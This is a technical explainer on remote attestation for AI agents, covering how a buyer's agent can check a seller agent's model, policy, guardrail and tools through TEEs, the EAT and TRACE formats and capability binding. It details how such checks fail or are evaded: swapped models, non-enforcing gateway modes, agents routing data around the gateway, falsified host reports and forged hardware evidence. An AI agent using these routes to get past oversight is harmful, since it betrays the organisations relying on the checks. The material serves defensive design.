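# Remote attestation of AI agents: checking another agent's governance without trusting its developer

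## What remote attestation is and what an agent's governance consists of

In remote attestation, a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of the software and configuration it is running. Engineers developed it for laptops and servers so that, for example, a company network could refuse a laptop with altered firmware. It is now also useful for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans a task, acts through tools and reads the results in a loop. Agents from different companies have begun to deal with one another directly, so each side has reason to check what the other is running.

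Suppose a buyer's agent is about to send confidential order data (quantities, target prices, delivery dates) to a seller's agent. The company that built and operates the seller's agent, its developer, has published a policy that forbids the agent to pass such data to anyone outside the sale, and promises that the policy is in force. But a company cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of another company's agent, or recall data after sharing it, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. If the seller's agent passes the data on, the buyer is left with a contract dispute or a lawsuit, which proceeds at human speed. The buyer's agent therefore needs to know whether the policy is in force before it sends anything.

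The seller's agent cannot prove its policy is enforced by saying so. A language model can output "I never disclose order data" whether or not any program enforces the policy, and the developer can put that sentence in its instructions. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training and intended use, has no cryptographic tie to the model in service. The same is true of a published policy, so it isn't proof either. A policy can also go unenforced by mistake. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, consider a developer who skips or merely misconfigures a guardrail, a program that inspects an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. An outsider cannot distinguish either case from one in which the guardrail runs as the developer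 claims.

Login credentials use cryptography to establish who is calling, but they don't establish what is running. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, measured the difference in a simulated federation of organisations. An attacker replaced the model behind an agent while the agent's key and certificate stayed the same. Identity and certificate checks stopped none of the 75 attempts, because the substitute model did its job. When the simulation also compared the running model with the approved one, it stopped all of them. When the attacker instead edited the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the models' own refusals stopped 27% of attempts, and comparing the prompt with the approved version stopped all of them.

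Those comparisons ran inside a single process, where no dishonest party could falsify them. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, an agent's own host produces the report about the agent, and they acknowledge that a compromised host can falsify it. In the buyer's case, the host belongs to the developer, whose word was already in doubt.

### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-384, the function that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses in its Nitro Enclaves product, produces a 384-bit hash, written as 96 hexadecimal digits. The same file always produces the same hash, and according to the security vendor Anjuna, changing one bit of the code changes the whole hash. Nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same SHA-384 hash. Two parties can therefore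 check that they have the same program by comparing 96 digits instead of two full copies. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but not whether a policy in them is good.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key and signs messages with it. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but nobody without the private key can make a valid one. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not that the message is true. A developer who held the private key could sign a false measurement, so the reliability of an attestation depends mostly on where the key is stored and what can use it to sign.

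The verifier must also know whose public key it has. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party. The key that signed the certificate may need its own certificate, and so on up a chain that ends at the trust anchor, a key the verifier already accepts without further proof. AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* describes a scheme in which each attestation document includes the certificate for the key that signed it, along with the intermediate certificates. The verifier links them in order up to Amazon's root certificate and checks that each is within its validity period. AWS publishes the root certificate and its hash so that a verifier can confirm it has the right file.

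AWS's attestation documents carry elliptic-curve signatures, and its root certificate has a lifetime of 30 years, a long time to rely on one signature scheme. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, so the public cannot tell whether elliptic-curve signatures are affected. They see no immediate threat, and the newer post-quantum standards do not share the weaknesses. Replacing weak cryptography is particularly difficult for attestation because some of its keys and algorithms are in hardware. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that the US National Security Agency warned, three days before the companies' announcement, that owners may find such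 hardware difficult or impossible to update after buying it.

### The parties and the protected environment

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a common vocabulary for the parties to an attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which engineers usually cite as RFC 9334, defines it.

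| Role | What it does | In the order example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence, a signed statement about its own state | The seller's agent together with the machine it runs on |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with expected values and issues a verdict, the attestation result | A checking service that the buyer chooses, or the buyer's agent itself |
| Relying party | Acts on the verdict | The buyer's agent, which sends the data or withholds it |
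| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware or keys in a signed statement, an endorsement | The chip maker or cloud company |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect from an approved system, the reference values | Whoever can derive them from the published code |

Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice the relying party makes, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system that can inform that choice. In one of their use cases, which is close to the buyer's, an organisation that holds confidential data assesses the state of the system requesting it and releases the data only if that state satisfies the organisation's policies.

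A separate part of the attester has to measure the agent, because a modified agent measuring itself could report the hash of the unmodified one. RFC 9334 gives the example of a computer that starts in layers. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then hashes the operating system's kernel before starting that. Nothing measures the bottom layer, which engineers call a root of trust, so the verifier relies on an endorsement to accept it.

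On an ordinary server, the operator can still do a great deal to programs once they are running, and in the order example the operator is the developer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a machine that is protected from the machine's operator and can measure its contents and produce evidence. Phones use TEEs to guard fingerprints and keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". The developer can decide what to load into a TEE but, short of an attack on the hardware itself, cannot alter it afterwards from outside or obtain a signature over a measurement that the platform did not take. The buyer now has to trust whoever makes the TEE instead of the developer. With Nitro Enclaves that is AWS, whose hypervisor (the software that divides a physical server into virtual machines) takes the measurements and issues the signed documents.

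Remote attestation predates AI agents. In the early 2000s an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, standardised the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small chip that stores hashes of a computer's firmware and operating system as it starts and can sign them for a remote party. Researchers soon wanted more than start-up hashes. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes how Sailer and colleagues linked attestation to access control, how Haldar and colleagues proposed attesting higher-level properties of a program instead of its exact code, and how Kil and colleagues argued that the state at start-up is not enough evidence about a system that keeps running. Meanwhile, chipmakers developed hardware to isolate software. Intel's SGX, which reached the market in 2015, isolated part of a single program. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX later protected whole virtual machines, so developers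 could move existing software in with little change. Nvidia then extended the protection to graphics processors (GPUs) with its H100. Because large language models run on GPUs, big models could not run at practical speed inside the protected area until then.

### The basic procedure

Jin and colleagues set out the exchange between attester and verifier in a few symbols.

1. The platform loads a program *f* into a TEE and records its measurement *m*, a hash that depends on *f*'s code.
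2. The program runs on a public input *x*, and possibly on a secret input *s*, and produces the output *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*).
3. The program computes a commitment to the input and output, *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), and hands it to the platform.
4. The platform signs *m* and *d* together with its attestation key. The signed document, σ, is the evidence.
5. The verifier checks that the signature on σ is valid and its certificate chain ends at the trust anchor, that *m* equals the reference value *m*\*, and that *d* equals the hash the verifier computes from its own copies of *x* and *r*.

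If all three checks pass, the platform works as its maker describes, and nobody has extracted its key, then a TEE on that platform was running exactly the program whose hash is *m*\*, and this program requested a signature over the hash of *x* and *r*. To conclude that *f* produced *r* from *x*, the verifier must also confirm from *f*'s published code that the program computes *d* from its real input and output and offers no other route to the signing step. If *f* would commit to any string it was given, the check on *d* would pass even if *f* had not produced *r* from *x*.

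Attestation establishes very little about *s*. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, *f* is a wrapper around a public guardrail, and *s* is the developer's entire agent. The developer keeps *s* private and loads it after the platform has taken its measurement, so *m* is the same whichever agent is loaded. A user learns that this guardrail was applied in producing the response, but not which model or system prompt was used.

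Jin and colleagues also tried to defeat each check. When they changed a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 trials. When they altered a random byte of the signed document, the signature was invalid in all 100 trials. When they altered the response on its way to the user, the hash of input and response was wrong in all 100 trials. These trials show that the implementation performs the checks correctly, but they did not test whether the TEE itself can be broken. Checking the signature alone would not have been enough. For example, if a developer starts a Nitro enclave in debug mode, it produces attestation documents with valid signatures but with every measurement set to zeros, and a verifier that checked only the signature would accept them.

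σ concerns a response that already exists, but the buyer wants evidence before it sends its data. Its agent can therefore first run the procedure on a harmless request that contains no order data, only a nonce, a fresh random number that keeps the seller's side from presenting old evidence as new. The AWS document has optional fields for a nonce and a public key. If *f* generated that key inside the TEE and never releases the private half, the buyer's agent can encrypt the order data with the public key, and no other program can read the data in transit.

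In accounting, "attestation" means that an auditor examines evidence about a company's claim, such as a claim that it controls access to customer data, and signs an opinion on it. The opinion is a person's judgement, often about controls over a period of months, and it can address whether a policy is any good. Remote attestation establishes only that two hashes are equal, for one machine on one occasion, and involves no such judgement. The two can work together, since an auditor can read a policy once and a machine can then show, each time, that it has loaded the same text. They are poor substitutes for each other, and Jin and colleagues doubt that an auditor could do the machine's part among agents on many platforms, where no single auditor has everyone's trust.

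### What it means for governance to be intact

So far *f* has been any program. An agent consists of several programs and a good deal of data, and a developer can change one part while the others stay as they were. Reid and colleagues divide an agent into a model, a harness that runs the loop and turns the model's output into actions, and a scaffold that supplies tools and memory. Attestation needs a finer list:

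- the model weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how the model responds
- the system prompt
- the tools, meaning the functions and outside services that the agent can call, such as email or a database
- the policy, the rules on what the agent may do (in the example, no order data to anyone outside the sale)
- the guardrail that applies those rules
- the memory, whatever the agent stores in one session and reads in a later one
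- the surrounding software, which runs the loop and determines whether a message passes through the guardrail at all

An agent's governance consists of the parts that limit what it may do: its policy, guardrails, permitted tools, system prompt and approved model, and the controls on who can change them. Memory is not governance in this sense, but it still matters to the buyer, because an agent that stores an order on Monday can disclose it on Friday.

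"Governance intact" can then be defined for specific parts at a specific time. Let *P* be a list of parts, *m*ₚ(*t*) the measurement of part *p* as it stands at time *t*, and *m*ₚ\* its reference value. Governance is intact with respect to *P* at time *t* if *m*ₚ(*t*) = *m*ₚ\* for every *p* in *P*. This condition concerns files and programs, and how far it supports conclusions about the agent's conduct is a separate question.

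A verifier needs to know when a measurement was taken as well as what it covers. Birkholz and colleagues note that an attester's state can change immediately after it produces evidence. A nonce shows that the platform signed the evidence after the verifier chose the nonce, but the platform may have taken the measurement much earlier, perhaps when the machine started. This gap is harmless for a program that nobody can alter once it has loaded. But if the developer can edit the system prompt while the agent runs, an old measurement may describe a prompt that is no longer in use. An agent's governance therefore includes the controls on change as well as the things those controls protect.

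For *P*, a buyer worried about onward disclosure needs the list to include at least the policy, the guardrail and the surrounding software. If the list omits the surrounding software, the policy and the guardrail can both match their reference values while the agent sends the order data out through a tool call that bypasses the guardrail.

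## Listing the parts of an agent's governance that can be measured

To check the parts on its list, the buyer's agent needs each one as a claim, a named value that a program can compare with a reference value. In 2025 the IETF published a standard format for signed sets of claims, the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), with general claims such as a device identifier, a software name and a nonce. EAT has no claims for a model, a policy or a list of tools, but two proposals from 2026 add them.

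One signature can cover both a hash that a processor computed and a sentence that the developer typed, so the buyer has to ask where each value came from. A value is *measured by hardware* if the platform itself hashed the bytes as it loaded them. It is *computed by measured software* if a program inside the TEE computed it and the platform had measured that program, so anyone who reads the program's code can learn how it produces the value. Any other value is *asserted*, which means that somebody wrote it in and the signature does not show that it is true.

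### The EAT profile for AI agents

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026) defines 13 claims, two of them only for mobile networks. Three are always hashes: one covers the model's weights and architecture, another its computational graph, and the third its "input policy". Most of the others are text, numbers or lists, including a model identifier, an identifier for the training data, the owner, how long the agent retains data ("none", "session" or "24h"), and the addresses of the services it may call.

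These claims fit the buyer's question only loosely. In this draft, an input policy limits the context in which an agent may operate, for instance by geography, whereas the seller's promise is about where data goes afterwards. The closest claim is `allowed-apis`, the list of addresses. If it contained only the seller's own stock and invoicing services, and some program enforced it, the agent would have few ways to send order data elsewhere. But the token has no claim for a guardrail that would enforce the list. It also has none for the system prompt, though Messous and colleagues mention prompts and tools as possible later additions.

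A token can also contain other tokens. In one of the draft's examples, a platform's token contains a token for each of two agents, and the first agent's token contains one for each of its two models. If a buyer's counterpart hands work to a second agent, the buyer could therefore ask for evidence about both. Different owners can sign different layers, and a lead verifier passes each layer to a verifier that holds the right trust anchor. If one layer fails, the whole attestation fails, unless the deployment's policy explicitly accepts partial trust.

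In the draft's diagram of layered trust, the platform's owner signs the layer for the TEE, and the agent's operator signs the layer that contains the model's hash. In the order example, the operator is the developer, so the buyer should treat that hash as the developer's statement until the buyer has checked the hash against the platform's own measurement. Messous and colleagues intend this check to be possible. In their design, the platform measures the agent's code and configuration when the TEE starts, so a trusted layer, rather than the agent, reports the model's hash. However, they only recommend a link to hardware "where available", and a token can follow the profile without one.

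The profile is an individual submission to the IETF and has no official standing. Such drafts lapse after six months unless renewed or replaced. The February 2026 version was valid until August 27.

### The TRACE record

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, covers more of an agent's governance. OPAQUE (2026), the confidential-computing company behind the format, says it first presented TRACE at an industry conference in June 2026, with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as founding collaborators. On August 25 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that houses open-source projects, announced that OPAQUE had contributed the specification and that the foundation would govern it independently of any vendor. Both announcements named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as host of the technical work. According to a correction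 in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), the two organisations later removed every mention of the coalition from their statements.

OPAQUE has a commercial interest in the format's success. Its chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, leads TRACE. In *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, Siddique (2026) proposes that producing the evidence should be free and open, while vouching for it at scale would be a business. He concedes that a format governed in practice by its largest implementer tends to drift towards that implementer's needs. It is hard to judge how widely TRACE is relied on. The foundation counted nearly 135,000 downloads of its reference library in ten weeks, but such counts include automated installations.

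The format is also still changing. Version 0.1 came out in June. AgenTrust's *cMCP* (2026), the documentation for the reference software, labels its records version 0.2 and warns that incompatible changes may come before version 1.0.

AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026) includes a sample record for a payments agent. Like the Huawei draft's output, it is an Entity Attestation Token. It contains:

- the model's provider, name and version, with a digest (another word for a hash) of its weights
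- the type of TEE and its measurement
- a hash of the policy bundle, the set of files that contain the rules, and the enforcement mode
- a label for the sensitivity of the data
- a hash of the tool transcript, the log of the agent's tool calls, with the number of calls
- build provenance, a statement of how the software was built from its source
- a verifier's verdict, a link to a public log and a public key

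The enforcement mode is easy to overlook. cMCP is a gateway between an agent and its tools, which communicate over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for tool calls. The gateway checks each call against the policy, and its mode determines what happens to forbidden calls. In "enforcing" mode it blocks them, in "advisory" mode it logs them and lets them through, and in "silent" mode it lets them through without logging them. The policy hash is the same in all three modes, so a buyer that compared only the hash would accept a seller whose gateway forwards every forbidden call. This could easily happen by accident, since AgenTrust's quick-start configuration uses advisory mode to make the first trial easier.

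### A record for the seller's agent

Suppose the seller runs such a gateway inside a TEE on an AMD processor. The rest of its agent runs on an ordinary server, calls a closed model through another company's API, and has three tools: a stock database, an invoicing service and email. The table combines fields from both formats.

| Field | The seller's entry | Where the value comes from | Standing |
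|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime measurement | Hash of what the TEE held at launch | AMD's firmware hashes it | Measured by hardware |
| Policy bundle hash | Hash of the rules, including the one on order data | The gateway hashes the files at start-up | Computed by measured software |
| Enforcement mode | Enforcing | The gateway reads it from a configuration file that it has hashed | Computed by measured software |
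| Tool catalogue | Hash of the list of three tools | The gateway hashes the list | Computed by measured software |
| Tool transcript | Hash and number of calls | The gateway logs each call that passes through it | Computed by measured software |
| Model name and version | Those of the closed model | The seller's configuration | Asserted |
| Weights digest | A hash | The seller's configuration | Asserted |
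| Data retention | "Session" | The seller's configuration | Asserted |
| Build provenance | A statement about the gateway's build | The build service | Asserted by a third party |
| Verdict | "Affirming" | A verifier named in the record | Asserted by a third party |

Only the runtime measurement comes straight from the hardware, and four other rows depend on it. When cMCP starts, it hashes its own installed code, the policy bundle and the configuration. On AMD and Intel machines, it then puts the result in a field of the hardware report that software inside the TEE fills in. The processor signs this field regardless of its contents, so on its own the result is only a program's measurement of itself. It is reliable if the runtime measurement covers the gateway's code or a loader that checks that code before starting it. If the runtime measurement covers only the virtual machine's firmware,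 the four computed rows become assertions. The buyer should therefore find out exactly what the runtime measurement includes before looking at the policy hash.

The verdict row is useful only if the buyer trusts the verifier that issued the verdict. A seller could put any verifier's name in the record, including that of a service it runs itself.

The table has no row for the agent's system prompt or surrounding software. Siddique says explicitly that a record today covers only the gateway boundary, meaning which tools the agent called through the gateway, how the policy decided each call and which policy the gateway had loaded. Every row in the table can therefore be correct while the agent bypasses the gateway and reaches the email service directly. The seller could close this gap by moving the surrounding software into a measured TEE, or by having a measured component block all network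 traffic that doesn't pass through the gateway. AgenTrust offers a sandbox for confining the agent but describes it as experimental. The tool servers are also outside the boundary, so the record gives no evidence about what the invoicing service does with an order.

### The weights digest of a model behind an API

AgenTrust's sample record lists one of Anthropic's Claude models and gives a SHA-256 digest of its weights. The sample's values are only illustrations, but no program on the agent's side could compute this digest for a real record. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, and an agent that uses the model through an API only exchanges text with a remote server. The digest would have to be copied from something the provider stated, or invented. The buyer has no published file to compare it with, and the processor's signature on the record does not show that the digest is correct.

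Messous and colleagues are more cautious. When an agent reaches proprietary weights through a cloud API, they recommend an entry with a model identifier, which the verifier can match against an endorsement from the provider. This avoids a hash that nobody on the agent's side could have computed. But the endorsement can only establish that the provider has a model with that identifier. Showing that this agent's requests went to that model requires evidence from the provider's servers or tests of the model's output.

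If the seller's program that sends the requests runs in the TEE, the buyer can still learn from its measured code which address it connects to, how it checks the provider's certificate and which model name it asks for. The buyer then knows which model the agent requested from which company, but relies on the company to run that model.

The field can be much stronger for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The seller can load the weights file into a TEE, where measured software can hash it during loading, and the buyer can compute the reference value from its own copy. The field's name and format stay the same, but its value is now computed rather than asserted.

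### Why the exact bytes matter

A hash function takes a string of bytes, and most items on the buyer's list are not yet a single string of bytes. For example, a policy with two settings could be written in the common data format JSON as `{"share":"none","retain":"session"}` or as `{"retain":"session","share":"none"}`. Programs that read JSON settings treat the two as equivalent, but their hashes are unrelated. Adding a space after a colon or using a different line ending also changes the hash. If the seller hashes one form and the buyer hashes another, an honest agent fails the check.

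The usual remedy is a canonical serialisation, a rule that gives each piece of content exactly one byte form. For JSON, RFC 8785 fixes the order of property names, the spacing and the number format, and cMCP applies it to a record before signing. A policy bundle is a directory of files, so it needs a further rule that sets the order in which to hash the files and whether to include their names. cMCP has a command that checks a bundle against an expected hash before deployment, so a buyer and seller who both use it will at least apply the same rule.

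Messous and colleagues define each digest as the hash of the artifact's "canonical serialization" but do not specify one for weights, graphs or policies. They recommend hashing the saved model file instead of the numbers in memory, and give ONNX and PyTorch files as examples, but the same weights saved in these two formats produce different hashes. Each digest also begins with a number that identifies the hash function. The draft uses −44 for SHA-384, but the registry it refers to assigns −44 to SHA-512, so a verifier that followed the registry would compute the wrong hash and reject a genuine model.

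When a hash check fails for no evident reason, the buyer's easiest solution is to ask the seller which hash to expect, but then the buyer is relying on the seller's word again. A usable claim therefore has to name the hash function and the exact file or serialisation rule before anyone computes a hash.

### Tying a certificate to the tool list

An agent's tools can change while its program stays the same. An agent can discover a new tool through MCP or a plugin marketplace and call it within the same session. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an organisation that certifies an agent to generate code and run unit tests. The agent then acquires a web browser, but its certificate remains valid. Zhou calls this silent capability escalation. In the order example, the seller's agent might pass the buyer's check when its tools are a stock database and an invoicing service, then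 gain an email tool an hour later.

A TEE by itself does not prevent an agent from gaining new tools while its hash stays the same. If the measured program was already able to load new tools, loading them does not change the hash, because the tool list arrives after the measurement.

Zhou's remedy, capability binding, ties the certificate to the agent's tool list. The issuer makes an entry for each tool with its identifier, version, permissions and a hash of its code, serialises the entries in a canonical form and hashes the result with SHA-256. The issuer then signs a certificate containing this hash, *H*\*. Let *H*(*t*) be the same hash computed over the tools the agent has at time *t*. A service grants access only if *H*(*t*) = *H*\*. Adding a tool, altering its code or widening its permissions changes *H*(*t*), and the agent loses access until a person or organisation approves the new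 list and issues a new certificate. Conversation history and stored preferences aren't hashed, so ordinary use leaves the certificate valid. Routine tool updates invalidate it because each entry includes the version number, so an agent with many frequently updated tools will need new certificates often.

Zhou's verification procedure takes the current tool list as an input, so its reliability depends on who supplies the list. A dishonest seller could supply the old one. Zhou's threat model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that an attacker can compromise agents but not the people and organisations that certify them, and here the buyer relies on the seller as a certifier. Capability binding and attestation must therefore be used together. A measured gateway that every tool call must pass through can compute *H*(*t*) from the tools it actually permits.

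The hash is also weaker for closed-source tools. For an open-source tool, it covers the source code, but for a closed one, Zhou hashes only the public description: the name, the version and the format of its inputs and outputs. The company behind a closed invoicing service could therefore start copying orders to a third party without changing the hash. The alert described in Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* has a related limit. It is meant to detect a "rug pull", in which someone silently changes the description or input format of a previously safe tool. The alert compares these with a stored baseline, so it misses code changes that leave both the same.

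Even a complete and accurate tool list doesn't tell the buyer how the seller's agent will use each tool. Email may be on the approved list because the agent has to send order confirmations, but the agent could also use it to send the buyer's target prices to a competitor. Binding the list only limits which functions the agent can call, so the permissions and the policy have to limit what it sends through them.

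Sellers may not want to show a customer every tool they use. Zhou offers a variant that uses the BBS+ signature scheme, which lets an agent prove that its certificate is valid and meets a stated condition without disclosing the rest. Verification takes 13.8 milliseconds instead of 97 microseconds, about 142 times as long, but this is still short compared with the seconds a model may need to respond.

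### Checks inside the agent's own process

Many frameworks for building agents compare hashes without any remote evidence. In the simulated federation that Nguyen and Husain built, for example, a monitor runs in the agent's own process and checks the model, the system prompt and a search tool. It checks the tool by comparing its module and function name with the approved ones. Comparing the model and tool takes 0.2 microseconds, and the result is unsigned. Nguyen and Husain point out that a signature would add nothing, since no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement.

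These checks detect a change made by someone who can alter the agent but not the monitor. Even then, the tool check catches a poisoned tool in a different module but would miss an edit to the function's body that left its name and module unchanged. The checks offer no protection against the machine's owner. AgenTrust makes the same point about policy files. An administrator can replace the policy after its approval, and the program that should detect this runs under an operating system that the administrator controls. The administrator can also change a refusal to an approval in memory, or use the signing key to write a new log. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* describes its own in-process check, a keyed hash over records about other agents, as a way to detect accidental corruption.

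The package that Nguyen and Husain released separately from their simulation does send a signed report to the other organisation. The calling organisation's own certificate authority writes the approved model, tool list and prompt hash into the agent's identity token, and its host reports what is running now. The receiver compares the two. This is useful if an outsider has tampered with the agent and the host still reports accurately. But the calling organisation supplies both the token and the report, so it can make them match if it is itself dishonest.

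TRACE records can have the same weakness. On a machine without a supported TEE or security chip, cMCP starts only in a developer mode, and the records it signs there have no hardware report. Their signatures are valid and their policy hashes may well be right, so the buyer's agent has to check separately for the hardware report and reject any record that lacks one.

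## Choosing whom to trust in the developer's place

The buyer can rely on the policy hash in the seller's record only if AMD's firmware works, AMD's keys are secret and nobody has tampered with the server. Attestation moves trust from the developer to other parties, so it helps only if those parties are more reliable than the developer, or at least have no reason to help the developer deceive the buyer.

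A fault or a lie in any of four places could get a false measurement past the buyer's checks. The chip maker creates the attestation keys and writes the firmware that takes the measurements. The operator runs the server and has physical access to it. The boot firmware, the first program to run inside a protected virtual machine, usually comes from the cloud company and can alter everything that starts after it. The fourth is a verdict service, a verifier that someone else runs for the buyer.

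The table shows what the buyer has to believe about each. Much of the table comes from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay from the first half of 2026 by an engineer at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs.

| Platform | Chip maker | Operator | Boot firmware | Verdict service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | Very little, since the processor's maker signs nothing | AWS measures and signs honestly, and no AWS insider interferes | AWS's own software works as AWS describes | None needed: the buyer checks one AWS signature |
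| Intel TDX on a whole physical server | Intel's firmware measures correctly and its keys are secret | Nobody with access to the server has attacked it | The measured firmware is harmless, and the tenant may be able to choose it | Optional: Intel's service, or Intel's library on the buyer's machine |
| AMD SEV-SNP on a whole physical server | AMD's security processor measures correctly and its keys are secret | Nobody with access has attacked the server, and it has AMD's latest fixes | As for TDX | Optional: the buyer can check AMD's signatures itself |
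| Nvidia confidential GPUs | Nvidia's keys and firmware are sound, as well as Intel's or AMD's | The GPU evidence comes from the same computer as the processor evidence | Nvidia's GPU firmware and driver are harmless | Often Nvidia's own |
| Azure, on TDX or SEV-SNP | As for Intel or AMD | Microsoft protects the server | Microsoft's added layer matches the source it published | Microsoft's own, or a complicated check of the raw evidence |
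| Google Cloud, on TDX or SEV-SNP | As for Intel or AMD | Google has the server, and protects it | Google's firmware is harmless, although its source is secret | Optional for an ordinary virtual machine, Google's own for its container product |

Nitro Enclaves are the easiest to check, because one signature covers both the measurement and AWS's ownership of the machine. They also require the most trust in AWS. Nitro does not encrypt an enclave's memory, so it does not protect against an AWS employee with physical access to the server. TDX and SEV-SNP do encrypt memory, and the chip maker certifies the signing key.

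Nvidia's scheme for confidential GPUs uses a confidential virtual machine on the processor as its trust anchor, according to researchers quoted in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. If the seller runs an open-weight model on an Nvidia GPU, the buyer therefore has to trust both Nvidia and the processor's maker, Intel or AMD, and a failure at either company can defeat the check.

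### Boot firmware that outsiders cannot rebuild

Google publishes the boot firmware for its confidential virtual machines as a binary file and signs the file's measurements. A verifier can therefore confirm that a virtual machine started with the file Google intended. But Google keeps the source code secret and builds the firmware with proprietary tools, so nobody outside the company can rebuild the file and compare hashes. Outsiders would have to reverse-engineer the file to learn what it does.

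Even if the firmware file is harmless, Google could plant a back door through the tables that the host gives a virtual machine at startup. These tables describe the hardware and contain code that the operating system runs with access to private memory. *Physical integrity* points out that Google publishes no signed reference values for them, so a verifier cannot distinguish an ordinary set of tables from a malicious one.

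Azure adds a layer of Microsoft software, called a paravisor, beneath the customer's operating system. On TDX, Intel's launch measurement covers the paravisor but not the operating system. The operating system's measurements come from a virtual TPM that the paravisor manages, so the buyer learns about the seller's gateway only through Microsoft's software. Microsoft has published the paravisor's source, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running copy came from it. Microsoft's documentation describes this part of the process as "opaque to the user".

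How much this matters depends on whom the buyer suspects. Only Google could use a back door in Google's firmware, and Google has no obvious reason to help a seller leak order data. The problem is much more serious if the cloud company is the developer, or if a government can tell it what to do. A seller can avoid the problem by renting a whole physical server. In 2024 the French hosting company OVH announced such servers with TDX and no proprietary firmware in the chain of evidence.

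### Who runs the verifier

The buyer can compare the evidence with reference values itself or accept someone else's verdict. Cohere, a language model developer, uses both methods in Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs its models inside TEEs. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that the processor determines which method is used.

On AMD processors, a proxy on the customer's machine sends the deployment a nonce and receives the raw evidence. The proxy checks the evidence against AMD's certificates and an approved policy, and refuses to connect if either check fails. Engineers call this the background-check model.

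On Intel processors, the deployment uses what engineers call the passport model. It sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, a service that Intel runs. If the evidence matches the policy, the service issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes, and the customer's proxy then checks Intel's signature on the token.

On the Intel route, a break-in or a mistake at Intel's service could give a Model Vault customer a false pass. The AMD route doesn't rely on such a service to check the processor, but it still relies on one for the GPU, because the proxy uses Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service to compare the GPU's measurements with Nvidia's reference values.

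The customer already depends on Intel for the processor's keys, so the risk that Intel's service adds is that someone could compromise the service while the chips are sound. Intel lets customers check for this by submitting a token and receiving SGX evidence that every component that issued it was running unmodified code. This guards against a rogue employee at the service, but not against Intel as a whole, because Intel also certifies the keys behind the SGX evidence.

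A verdict service is less useful when the host runs it. Microsoft Azure Attestation examines machines in Azure, and Google has a similar service for Confidential Space, its product for running containers. The buyer learns from their tokens that Microsoft or Google is satisfied with a machine in its own data centre. That may be enough if the seller is an unrelated customer of the cloud. If the seller is the cloud provider itself, the buyer is again relying on the developer's word.

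The buyer also has to ask who wrote the verifier. Cohere's customers run the proxy themselves, but Cohere supplies it, along with the policies that contain the expected measurements. Cohere says that the code inside the TEE is open and that anyone can rebuild it and confirm the measurements. A customer who neither does this nor has someone else do it is still relying on Cohere. The buyer's agent should use a verifier from somebody other than the seller.

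### Legal compulsion

A company that does not want to deceive the buyer may still receive a legal order. In the United States, a national security letter demands records from a company and forbids it to tell the customer. According to *Physical integrity*, the government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023.

The essay describes how a government could defeat a TEE with the help of two companies. The cloud company controls the network, the host software and the firmware updates around the TEE, and could capture data as it enters or leaves. The chip maker may have kept the secrets it put into each processor, which would let it derive that processor's keys. The chip maker's part is speculative, according to the essay. The government would need help from both companies to obtain the encrypted data and the means to decrypt it.

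A demand for records does not obviously oblige a company to alter firmware or hand over signing keys, so the scenario requires wider legal powers than the letters provide. It is still a reason not to assume that a TEE is secure against the state in which its operator and chip maker do business. Dionna Glaze, who did much of Google's work on firmware transparency before she left for Apple in 2025, thought it was a mistake to try to remove the host from the trusted parties altogether. She saw a more modest purpose for the technology, "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

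Spreading the agent across several countries would not help the buyer much. If several operators run the same workload, one honest operator is enough to reveal that another has tampered with the output. But each operator that holds the order data can be compelled by a government to disclose it, so adding operators increases the risk of disclosure.

### When the developer has the machine

So far the developer has rented space on another company's server. If the seller instead runs its agent on servers in its own building, it is also the operator, and the buyer's evidence comes from a chip that the seller can open and tamper with. Researchers published three physical attacks on such chips in autumn 2025, and a fourth followed in September 2026.

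| Attack | Cost and time | Products affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000, under 45 minutes | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory | A signing key, with which they forged evidence that Intel's verification library accepted |
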